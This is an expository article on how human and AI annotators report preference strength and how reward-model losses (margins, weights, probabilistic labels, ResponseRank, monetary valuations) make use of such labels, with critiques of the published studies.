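Stated strength is noisy if it varies at random from one occasion to the next. It is inconsistent if it changes systematically with something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question. It is insensitive if it barely rises with the gap in quality between the two responses. Three imaginary annotators in the table each have one of these problems and judge the same three pairs twice.

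| Quality gap | Noisy annotator | Annotator swayed by wording | Insensitive annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, then 2 | 1, then 3 | 5, then 5 |
| 10 | 7, then 13 | 10, then 30 | 6, then 6 |
| 100 | 85, then 115 | 100, then 300 | 7, then 7 |

A developer can recover the true gaps by averaging the noisy annotator's answers. The second annotator's answers are three times as high under the second wording, and averaging more of them won't correct that, but using one wording throughout will at least keep the proportions right. The insensitive annotator has a scope elasticity of about 0.07 and passes every consistency test. A team of such annotators would agree perfectly with one another, much as the three groups in the Atlanta bird study all had a median of $25.

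Noise can also look like insensitivity when a scale has a minimum and a maximum. Suppose an annotator picks a grade from 1 to 3 at random 30% of the time and otherwise answers correctly. Pairs that deserve a 1 will average 1.3, and pairs that deserve a 3 will average 2.7. The averages differ by 1.4 instead of 2, even though the annotator responds correctly to size whenever they aren't answering at random.

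### Planted errors

The closest thing to a scope test comes from medicine. To check software that grades AI-written radiology reports, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (*RadMatch*, 2026) had a language model write three versions of the report on each of 100 CT scans, planting zero to seven clinically significant errors in each version. Two radiologists compared each of the 300 versions with the original, without knowing how many errors the version contained, and logged every error they found.

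The number of errors the radiologists logged rose with the number planted and averaged 70% to 84% of it. Even if the share fell from 84% with one planted error to 70% with seven, the scope elasticity would be about 0.9, close to proportional. So these radiologists were quite sensitive to the number of errors when their job was to count them.

Counting is the easiest case, however, because every error adds one to the total regardless of how the reader feels about it. Hsee and Rottenstreich expect this kind of calculation to follow size. The radiologists also ranked the three versions of each report, but nobody asked them how much better one was than another. They might have logged seven times as many errors in one version as in another and still called the one with fewer errors only "better".

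The radiologists judged only 29% of the errors they logged to be significant, even though Corbière and colleagues had intended every planted error to be. The number of planted errors alone is therefore a poor measure of the quality gap. If most of the seven errors wouldn't affect the patient's treatment, an annotator who sees only a modest difference could be right.

Similar data exist for translation. In a system called MQM, raters mark each error in a translation and how serious it is, and a formula turns the marks into a score. A researcher could compare this score with other people's overall ratings of the same translation. But expert marks contain mistakes too. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), researchers asked raters to correct existing error marks, some of which were false. Raters removed most of the false marks, but a minority of raters often left them in. Still, a second round of marking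 brought separate groups of raters into closer agreement.

An annotator's grade also can't reflect an error that the annotator missed. Confident writing may make errors easier to miss, because a reader has less reason to check an answer that sounds expert. If an annotator doesn't see the danger in fluent medical advice, the grade will be too weak, and asking the annotator to think harder about size won't help.

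### Strength and ratings in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2 has far more judgements than the radiology study, but no independent measure of quality. Three to five annotators judged most pairs. They first rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and several other qualities, then graded their preference from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three grades closest to one another and rounded the result.

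These averages cluster in the middle. About 22% were zero, which could happen only when annotators disagreed about the winner, and averages of 3 or −3 were the least common. Many of the pairs may really have been close, so this clustering isn't evidence of compression. The second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favoured whatever they read last.

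Annotators agreed only moderately before any filtering. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.489 for the raw grades. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the three closest grades for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those grades spanned more than two points. Dropping the pairs that averaged zero raised it to 0.878. The higher figures are mostly a product of the filtering, because it discarded grades that disagreed.

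Stated preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The two responses differed by one point in helpfulness in 58.0% of slight preferences, and by three or four points in 93.4% of the strongest preferences.

The correlation of 0.90 isn't good evidence of sensitivity, because the same annotators rated the responses and stated the strength of their preference in one sitting. A person who has just rated two responses 5 and 2 will naturally say that the first is much better. If annotators underrated the harm of a wrong drug dose in their ratings, they probably underrated it in their stated strength as well. The correlation would also still be 0.90 if every stated strength were half as large as it should be, because a correlation doesn't depend on the slope.

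Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, set aside one annotator's grade in HelpSteer3 and checked whether that annotator agreed with the others. They kept only cases where the others all favoured the same response. The annotator agreed 96.35% of the time when the others' average strength was 1.5 or lower, and in all 3,929 cases when it was higher.

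Perfect agreement in nearly 4,000 human judgements is suspicious, and filtering may explain it. If NVIDIA used the same rule for HelpSteer3 as for HelpSteer2, it dropped any pair with grades of 2, 2 and −1, because they span three points. It would have kept pairs with grades of 1, 1 and −1, which span two. Disagreement about the winner could then remain only among weak preferences, however the annotators had originally graded the pairs. Khorasani and colleagues conclude only that stronger grades predict the winner more reliably. They point out that nobody observed the true gap between the responses, so the data can't show whether the steps between grades are equal.

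### Rating one response and comparing two

Annotators' ratings and comparisons of responses agree much less when collected separately than they do in HelpSteer2. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of single responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, direct comparisons of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. They report that the two formats disagreed in 58% of human cases, but their table of 500 human comparisons gives 59.4%. They seem to have swapped the human figure with the one for GPT-3.5, which they also tested.

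Most of this disagreement involved ties. In about 45% of cases, one format produced a winner and the other produced a tie. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of cases. That is still about a third of the cases where both produced a winner, compared with the half expected by chance.

Noise accounts for some of the reversals. In a separate check, one annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. The pairs with conflicting results also tended to be closer in quality, so a small error could change the winner.

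Annotators may also attend to different things when comparing responses than when rating them separately. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the denser one down. Their abstract describes the opposite pattern, with density helping in ratings, so it is unclear which format favours dense responses.

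The evaluation format affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to choose the best of 64 responses. When human evaluators compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over the untrained model, and training on ratings raised it by 5.3. When the evaluators rated responses one at a time, the gains were 4.3 points for training on comparisons and 5 for training on ratings.

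In a more careful design, the same people used both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, with two students on each pair. The students rated each response from 1 to 5. In a separate session, they saw the same responses in pairs and said whether one was much better, a little better, or neither was better. They reported no difference in 20% of comparisons, a small one in 44% and a large one in 36%.

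The correlation between a student's stated strength and the difference in their own ratings was 0.55, compared with 0.90 in HelpSteer2. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because averaging and filtering raised the HelpSteer2 correlation. Giving the ratings and the stated strength in one sitting probably raised it too. The students picked opposite winners in the two formats about 12% of the time, close to Bansal and colleagues' 14.2%.

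Dsouza and Kovatchev think that ratings and comparisons may measure different things, but their results are also compatible with ordinary noise. On the full data, a student's answers in the two formats agreed slightly better (a weighted kappa of 0.54) than two students' answers in the same format (0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons). To isolate the effect of format, they would also have needed the students to answer twice in the same format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated their comparisons favoured the same response only 68% of the time.

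*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides better data for this question. Its 31,250 human annotations include both ratings from 1 to 5 and strong or weak preferences, with 25 ratings for each response. That is enough to average out much of the noise in the ratings and see what difference the format makes. As with PRISM-X, though, agreement between formats wouldn't rule out insensitivity.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

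Some annotators may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on human feedback takes for granted that an annotator's answer expresses a real preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They divide annotators' responses into four types, illustrated here with scores that PRISM participants gave to the same response on different occasions:

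- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and replies because the task requires it. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. One person gave a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
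- A measurement artefact comes from a faulty question or a careless reading. One person gave 47 and then 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt.
- A genuine preference reflects what the annotator actually values, though it may not be fully settled. One person gave 63 and then 85 to a response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether people give the same answer later, under a different wording, in a different order, and on other items that involve the same value. These checks can't reveal that two annotators understand the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can still answer consistently.

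Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to PRISM, looking for nearly identical material that one person had scored more than once. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. Only 65 of those 136 pairs involved identical responses, and in 44 of the 65 the responses also came from the same model. The researchers classified these 44 pairs by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one genuine but unsettled preference.

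They also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much wider search that matched nearly 44,000 pairs by their prompts. PRISM participants saw several models answer the same opening prompt, so many of these pairs were probably different answers to the same question. People should score a good answer and a bad one differently, so the 20% figure is more informative.

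The classification is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about such a reply. They acknowledge that other people might classify borderline cases differently. Because they examined only conflicting scores, they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among answers that look consistent.

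For the second check they used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They picked seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that in three of them both prompts asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

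The other four pairs come closest to a test of sensitivity, because one prompt in each was supposed to be more harmful. For example, one asked for a story about children tormenting a stray cat, and the other asked for days of abuse, with the cat's injuries and decline. In 65.1% of cases, people's ratings of the two prompts differed by 15 points or less. In 7.9%, they rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. (The main text defines the 65.1% as differences of 16 to 30 points in the expected direction, but the average ratings rule that out, so the definition in the appendix must be the right one.)

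On average, the more harmful prompt scored only 5 to 6 points higher in three of the pairs and 23 points higher in the fourth. The small gaps could reflect insensitivity, but Ghafouri and colleagues had one researcher decide which prompt was worse, and nobody measured how much worse. In one of the pairs, about gaining the trust of children online, the ratings also had little room to rise, with averages of 86 and 80.

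They then looked at whether inconsistent annotators change the overall result. To measure each person's consistency, they compared the variation in that person's ratings within one theme, such as self-harm, with the variation across random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts an average of 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half that difference, or about 6.6 points, rather than the shift of over 13 points that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

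Their most striking claim is that filtering annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with votes drawn from everyone, votes from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and votes from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to combine the two, giving 28 out of about 150 prompts. If so, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on about 11% of prompts, which is still a substantial effect when a developer has only five annotators for each prompt.

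Their measure of inconsistency may also penalise people for responding to differences in harm, because the prompts within a theme vary in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 40 to a mild self-harm prompt and 95 to a severe one has more variation within the theme than someone who gives both 95. A developer who filtered annotators this way could keep the ones who respond least to differences in harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

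Inconsistent ratings also don't establish that a person has no preference. Someone who holds a firm view but misreads one response can produce the same two scores as someone who clicks at random. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention isn't the whole explanation, because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content. They concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical. They also accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, as in many of the comparisons where a large stated strength matters most.

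### AI judges

Developers now often replace annotators with a language model that scores or compares responses. There is little direct evidence on how well such models report strength of preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev had four small models grade the same pairs as the students. Three models' grades had a correlation of between 0.2 and 0.25 with the students' answers, and the smallest model's grades had none. The largest model had eight billion parameters, so these results are a poor guide to the much larger models that developers can use as judges today.

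Essay marking provides better evidence of compression. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared scores from several AI judges with those of human markers on 977 essays from Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. On average, the AI judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points higher than the human markers did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower, so the gap between the two groups was 278 points smaller in the AI scores.

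Some of this compression may be an artifact of how the researchers grouped the essays. They seem to have used the human scores, which contain errors. The top fifth will include some essays that people marked too generously, and an independent marker would tend to score those lower. The reverse would happen in the bottom fifth. If grouping the essays by AI score instead made the human scores look compressed, such errors would explain at least part of the result.

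The judges also differed greatly in how harsh they were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays 189 points below the human markers on average, and Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above. Harshness matters less for training than compression does, because a judge that takes 189 points off both responses leaves the difference between them unchanged, while compression shrinks it.

An AI judge's scores can also depend on the numerical range of the scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports tests that changed only this range and converted the results to a common scale. Compared with an ordinary five-point scale, a shifted range lowered average scores by 7.5 points on one benchmark and 5.6 on another, and moved 24.0% of individual scores by more than 10 points. This is inconsistency rather than insensitivity, and a developer can avoid much of it by using the same scale throughout.

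When an AI counts errors to measure the quality gap between responses, a number suggested in the prompt can act as an anchor. In one example from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o reported one error in a passage when the prompt gave no number and six when the prompt suggested six. The extra errors were trivial or imaginary, such as the spacing around punctuation. In another example, Claude Haiku 4.5's count fell from 11 to 2 when the prompt suggested two. When the prompt suggested five, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported two, which was fewer than the passage contained. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often anchors have such large effects.

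An AI judge can also be right to keep its scores nearly the same as errors increase. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), an AI scorer's marks hardly changed until more than 30% of the characters in an answer were wrong. This was good performance because the scorer was supposed to mark the content and ignore the spelling, but it would be a serious failure in a spelling test.

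An AI's error counts are more trustworthy when it follows a more structured procedure. The software that Corbière and colleagues tested splits each radiology report into separate findings, matches them to the findings in the original, and then grades the differences. Radiologists who audited its decisions on 60 scans confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted, and its counts of significant errors agreed with radiologists' counts about as well as the radiologists agreed with one another. But its main score gives every significant error the same weight, so missing a blood clot in the lung of a patient whose doctor suspects one counts the same as missing a small gallbladder polyp that needs a follow-up scan.

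## How reward models use strength labels

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on which response won, so a developer who wants a reward model to learn from stated strength has to change the loss. Developers have required a larger score difference for stronger preferences, given those preferences more weight, or treated each grade as a probability. Some researchers infer strength from annotators' behaviour instead of asking them for it.

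### One comparison under four losses

For one comparison, let D be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one, and let m be the strength label. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Training lowers the loss by raising D. The strength of one comparison's upward push on D is the negative gradient of its loss with respect to D.

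| Method | Loss | Push on D | Push at D = 1, m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(D) | σ(−D) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | −log σ(D − m) | σ(m − D) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Weighted | −m log σ(D) | m σ(−D) | 0.27 | 0.81 | 8.07 |
| Grade as probability z | −z log σ(D) − (1 − z) log σ(−D) | z − σ(D) | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The last row sets z = σ(m), so a label of m = 1 becomes a probability of 73% and m = 3 becomes 95%.

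Suppose an annotator grades a spelling correction 1 and a medical correction 3, although the medical correction is worth 30 times as much. The column for m = 30 shows the push that an accurate label would have given. Compression damages the weighted loss most immediately, because the medical correction gets only three times the push of the spelling correction instead of 30 times. It also damages the margin loss, but later in training. At first the margin loss's push barely changes, because it can never exceed 1.

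### Margins

With a margin, the push stays above one half until D reaches m, so training separates the scores further when the label is larger. Suppose each comparison could be fitted separately and training stopped once the push fell to 0.05. D would then be m + 2.94. Labels of 1 and 3 would give score differences of 3.94 and 5.94, so the medical correction would count for 1.5 times as much as the spelling correction. Accurate labels of 1 and 30 would give 3.94 and 32.94, a ratio of 8.4 rather than 30, because a margin adds to the score difference instead of multiplying it.

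Meta used this loss for the models described in *Llama 2* (2023). Its annotators graded each preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta tried small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for these grades, and large margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often the reward model for helpfulness then picked the annotators' preferred response.

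| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margins helped most on the clearest pairs, which Meta considered the most important for improving the model, but overall accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point. Tripling the margins added almost nothing and slightly hurt accuracy on the closest pairs. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, one high and one low, and larger margins had a stronger effect. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this shift. Scores that fall into two clusters also show little about how much better a response is, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use the size of a score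 difference.

Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the margin helped less as Meta scaled up, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). One possible reason is that a large dataset contains many similar pairs, so the reward model can use annotators' consistency to learn which differences are clear. Another is that strong preferences become rarer as models improve. The share of "significantly better" grades had already fallen from batch to batch during Llama 2's development.

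Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that annotators for Llama 3 still chose among four grades of preference strength, but that Meta then merged the top two and discarded pairs given either of the other two. Meta therefore used the grades to select reliable comparisons, much as Anthropic had in 2022, and not to measure how much better a response was.

### Weights

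Wang and colleagues introduced the weighted loss with HelpSteer2-Preference. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the same comparison three times in the training data. The weight doesn't set a target for the score difference D, so if annotators always prefer the same kind of response, the loss keeps falling as D rises, whatever the weight.

Weights matter when comparisons conflict. Suppose that the longer response is slightly better in ten comparisons, and that the shorter one is much better in an eleventh because the longer one contains dangerous advice. Suppose also that the reward model can detect only the difference in length. If compressed labels give each slight preference a weight of 1 and the strong one a weight of 3, the total weight is 10 to 3 in favour of the longer response, and the loss is lowest when that response scores ln(10/3), or about 1.2, higher. If the strong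 preference gets its accurate weight of 30, the longer response scores about 1.1 lower. The compressed labels therefore make the reward model favour the wrong response. Real reward models detect much more than length, but the same kind of trade-off arises whenever they can't tell two cases apart.

Wang and colleagues compared the three losses on the same 6,766 training pairs, using weights or margins of 1, 2 and 3. They tested each reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. They repeated the comparison starting from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0 by itself.

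| Loss | Trained from scratch | Started from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Weighting scored highest both times, and it was the only loss that improved on the ratings model. Its advantage was small, however, and small differences are less trustworthy here because Wang and colleagues reported each model's best RewardBench score among several checkpoints. The results by category are also inconsistent. Annotators had instructions to choose "much better" when only one answer was correct, so weighting should help in the reasoning category, which compares correct answers with incorrect ones. It lowered the reasoning score from 97.9 to 96.0 when training started from scratch, but raised it from 95.4 to 96.7 when training started from the ratings model.

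Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why margins did worse. If a reward model ranks a "much better" pair correctly, with D = 1, the margin loss is 2.13, the same as if it ranked a "slightly better" pair the wrong way round, with D = −1. Training may therefore disturb a correct ranking to widen a score difference. The weighted loss is lower for the correct ranking (0.94) than for the incorrect one (1.31). This is a good argument against margins if the aim is to pick winners, but if the aim is to learn how much better a response is, a score difference of 1 is an error when the label requires 3.

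RewardBench can't show which aim a loss achieves, because it checks only which response the reward model scores higher. Changing a model's scores without changing their order would leave its results the same, even if a difference of 30 shrank to 3. The gain from weighting therefore shows that the grades contain useful information, but not that "much better" is worth three times "slightly better". Weighting may help simply because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, annotation errors are more common among slight preferences.

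Margins and weights haven't become standard, according to Lambert's textbook. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the margin as a common extension, but its formula uses the same margin, m, for every comparison, so it doesn't reflect strength. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tested several losses that act on the gap between scores and found that the plain loss gave the best overall balance. This result isn't evidence against strength labels, because the dataset records only which response won, according to Liu and colleagues, who used a version of it.

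A developer can also train a reward model without comparisons, by minimising the squared error in its predictions of ratings or even sums of money. The ratings model scored 93.0, about as good as the 92.7 from weighted comparisons alone. Its scores also have a fixed meaning, since 4 stands for a perfectly helpful response. The best comparison-based model gave RewardBench responses scores from about −33.5 to 2.7, and a score of −15 could be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of another response to the same prompt. Fixed ratings are easier to read but don't remove compression. If annotators rate a dangerous answer only two points below a safe one, the model learns to predict that same small gap.

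### Grades as probabilities

Liu and colleagues treat a grade as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the response. They propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer it. The label z is then 0.75 for "slightly better", 0.5 for a tie, and 1 for an outright preference.

In this loss, the push on D is z − σ(D), which is zero when the reward model's probability matches the label. A label of 0.75 therefore sets a target of D = ln 3, or about 1.1. If the reward model predicts 90%, training on this comparison moves the two scores closer together, which neither the margin loss nor the weighted loss would do.

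The labels m = 1 and m = 3, written as probabilities of 73% and 95%, set targets of 1 and 3, so the reward model reproduces the compressed ratio. For a target of 30, an annotator would have to predict that only one person in about 11 trillion would disagree. That is more people than exist, and no annotator can judge so small a probability, so this method can't express a ratio of 30 to 1 even when everyone answers perfectly.

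The method's one assumption about annotators is that, for any pair of responses A and B, their labels average to the true share of people who prefer A. If 80% of people prefer A, for example, 60% of annotators could choose A and 40% could call a tie, which counts as half, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Liu and colleagues call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

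But that average was accurate because high and low guesses cancelled out, which won't happen if most annotators avoid the top grade.

Near-unanimous preferences are a problem here, as they are for the Bradley-Terry formula. An annotator who followed the proposed guideline would give both the medical correction and the spelling correction a label close to 1. An annotator who called the corrected spelling "slightly better" because spelling matters little would report strength more usefully, but the loss would treat that label as a prediction that a quarter of people prefer the misspelled version.

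Liu and colleagues prove that, if their assumption holds, finer labels make it easier to learn from a limited sample than labels that record only the winner. When they tested two small language models with five possible labels instead of two, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% to 81.0% for one model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the other. Accuracy on data like the training data rose by less than half a percentage point.

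No human graded these pairs, however. A larger reward model supplied the probabilities, and the researchers drew the labels at random in a way that guaranteed the right average. The experiment shows that fine-grained labels help when they are unbiased, but it didn't test whether human grades are unbiased.

### Inferring strength without asking

A reward model trained only on which response won can still learn something about preference strength from how often one response is chosen over another. *ResponseRank* tested this on simulated data, where the true values are known. The sizes of a plain Bradley-Terry model's score differences had a correlation of about 0.5 with the sizes of the true differences. The model could learn strength this way by generalising from similar pairs.

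*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) instead sets margins from the reward model's own confidence, to avoid the expense of human grades. It reports better accuracy, but if that confidence comes from a bias, such as a preference for longer responses, the margins could reinforce the bias.

Agreement between annotators is a more independent signal. *ResponseRank* calculates it from MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each pair. It counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts the votes for the other response, and divides by four. If two people clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, the agreement is (2 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5. This measure still includes some stated strength, but counting slight preferences as 0.25 or 0.75 instead made little difference to the results.

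Collecting response times takes no extra work. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology, a person accumulates evidence for one option or the other until it reaches a threshold. Evidence builds up faster when the difference in value is larger, so quick decisions should indicate strong preferences. Experiments on choices between foods support this.

Comparing two AI responses takes much more reading than choosing a snack. Among comparisons by the same annotator in MultiPref, response time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement. When *ResponseRank* also controlled for length, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05. Some annotators are faster than others, and fatigue, boredom and experience also change people's speed. Someone who clicks carelessly will appear to have very strong preferences. The recorded time in MultiPref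 also included grading the strength of each preference, judging several qualities and writing justifications.

### ResponseRank

The ResponseRank method tries to cope with such confounders by using only the order of a signal, and only among comparisons where the signal should mean the same thing. It works in four steps:

1. Put the comparisons into groups, for example by annotator and length of text.
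2. Rank the comparisons in each group by apparent strength, with the quickest decision or the highest agreement first.
3. Add an artificial item with a fixed score of 0, called an anchor, to the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model to make these rankings probable, treating each comparison's score difference D as its strength.

The probability of a ranking comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. For a group of two comparisons, where the first is stronger, it is

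P = [e^D₁ / (e^D₁ + e^D₂ + 1)] × [e^D₂ / (e^D₂ + 1)]

and the loss is −log P. The 1 in each denominator comes from the anchor, since e^0 = 1. Ranking every comparison above the anchor teaches the reward model that the preferred response should score higher than the rejected one. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss is identical to the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose both score differences are 1. The push on D₁ is 0.58 and the push on D₂ is −0.15, so training raises D₁, the score difference for the stronger preference, and slightly lowers D₂. Labels of 1 and 3 give the same ranking as labels of 1 and 30, so compressing the labels does no harm as long as their order stays the same. But the reward model can't learn from a ranking that one difference is 30 times the other.

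The groups are necessary because a fast annotator may take ten seconds over a close pair while a slow one takes 20 seconds over an obvious one. A single ranking of all their decisions would put the close pair first. *ResponseRank* simulated five groups with very different speeds. When choices and times contained no other noise, the correlation between learned and true sizes was 0.67 with separate groups, 0.53 for the plain loss and 0.42 when all the comparisons went into one ranking. Ignoring the groups was therefore worse than ignoring response time altogether. (The text says that the single ranking stayed slightly above the plain loss, but the tables contradict this.)

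In these simulations, ResponseRank matched the plain loss with 61–83% of the data, depending on how the simulated people made decisions. The simulations are the most direct evidence that a training method can recover the size of a preference, but the same correlation can't be calculated for human data without knowing the true sizes.

*ResponseRank* therefore relied on a benchmark again for MultiPref. The table shows scores on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, averaged across 30 training runs.

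| Source of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | 52.6 |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random rankings | 47.7 |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, and both did much worse than the plain loss. Ranking by stated strength gained 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). This is a weak test of stated strength because MultiPref has only two grades. A comparison could be ranked only with one that the same annotator had given the other grade, and a third of comparisons had no such match.

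On held-out MultiPref data, stated strength seemed to help more, reaching 73.9% accuracy against 70.9% for the plain loss. But random rankings reached 72.2%, so part of that gain did not come from strength. The plain loss reached 74.2% when training stopped after two passes through the data instead of three.

Agreement clearly helped, and part of the reason seems to be that ResponseRank used only the order of the agreement scores. When the researchers treated the same scores as probabilities, the gain over the plain loss was only 0.5 points and not significant. ResponseRank with agreement also matched the plain loss's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, but it needed four annotations per pair to measure agreement, while the plain loss needed one. A developer with a fixed budget would want to know how the plain loss performs with four times as many annotations.

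## Asking annotators what a better response is worth in money

Whitfill and Slocum favour sums of money over grades, so they asked annotators how much they would pay for the better response and trained models on the answers. They support this approach with three experiments and a proof that comparisons alone can't always identify the best model. The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish that people name larger sums when the difference in quality is larger, and the experiments test that only slightly.

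### Two developers with identical data

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, Model 2 writes the better limerick, and the models are otherwise identical. One developer runs a health service and another runs an app for comic verse. The developers agree about which medical answer and which limerick is better, but they value the improvements differently.

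| Value of Model 1 over Model 2 | Medical question | Limerick | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the health service | +10 | −1 | +9 |
| To the verse app | +1 | −10 | −9 |

Ordinal feedback on the two prompts records only the plus and minus signs, which are the same for both developers. They would therefore collect identical data, and any training method that uses only that data has to give them the same model, which is wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the developers agree on all of them.

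The theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A developer could also ask annotators whether improving the medical answer matters more than improving the limerick. Their reply would still be ordinal, but it would distinguish the two developers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that reward models did better when they learned from a similar kind of comparison, between responses to different prompts. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that such comparisons assume a single scale of value for all prompts. Annotators also judge responses rather than improvements in these comparisons, so they may value a good medical answer above a good limerick even when the alternative medical answer was nearly as good.

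Whitfill and Slocum's proof doesn't show how much a developer could lose. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, derive a lower bound on the worst-case loss. They assume that a model learns a set of strategies early in training, and that later training only teaches it which strategy to use on each prompt. Because there are far more prompts than strategies, many prompts have to share one. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, every training method will, for some possible set of values, produce a model that is worse than the best available one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. Typical losses may be much smaller.

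Ordinal feedback may undervalue backtracking, where a model stops to reconsider its own reasoning. Zhao and colleagues took 50 maths and reasoning questions and chose two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. An AI judge preferred the one without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs. Backtracking usually makes an answer slightly more tedious but occasionally prevents a serious mistake, so it can be worth having even if it loses most comparisons.

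### Whether choice frequencies could fill the gap

The theorem treats every comparison as having a fixed winner, but real annotators are inconsistent. If their choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, a developer could calculate the size of every difference from how often annotators chose each response.

Whitfill and Slocum's objection concerns near-unanimous choices. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a developer would need to know in advance how inconsistency in people's choices relates to the strength of their preferences. Suppose the chance of choosing a response is proportional to its value, so that a response worth 3 beats one worth 1 three times in four. On another prompt, a response worth 300 would beat one worth 100 just as often, so the developer couldn't tell from the choices which prompt matters more.

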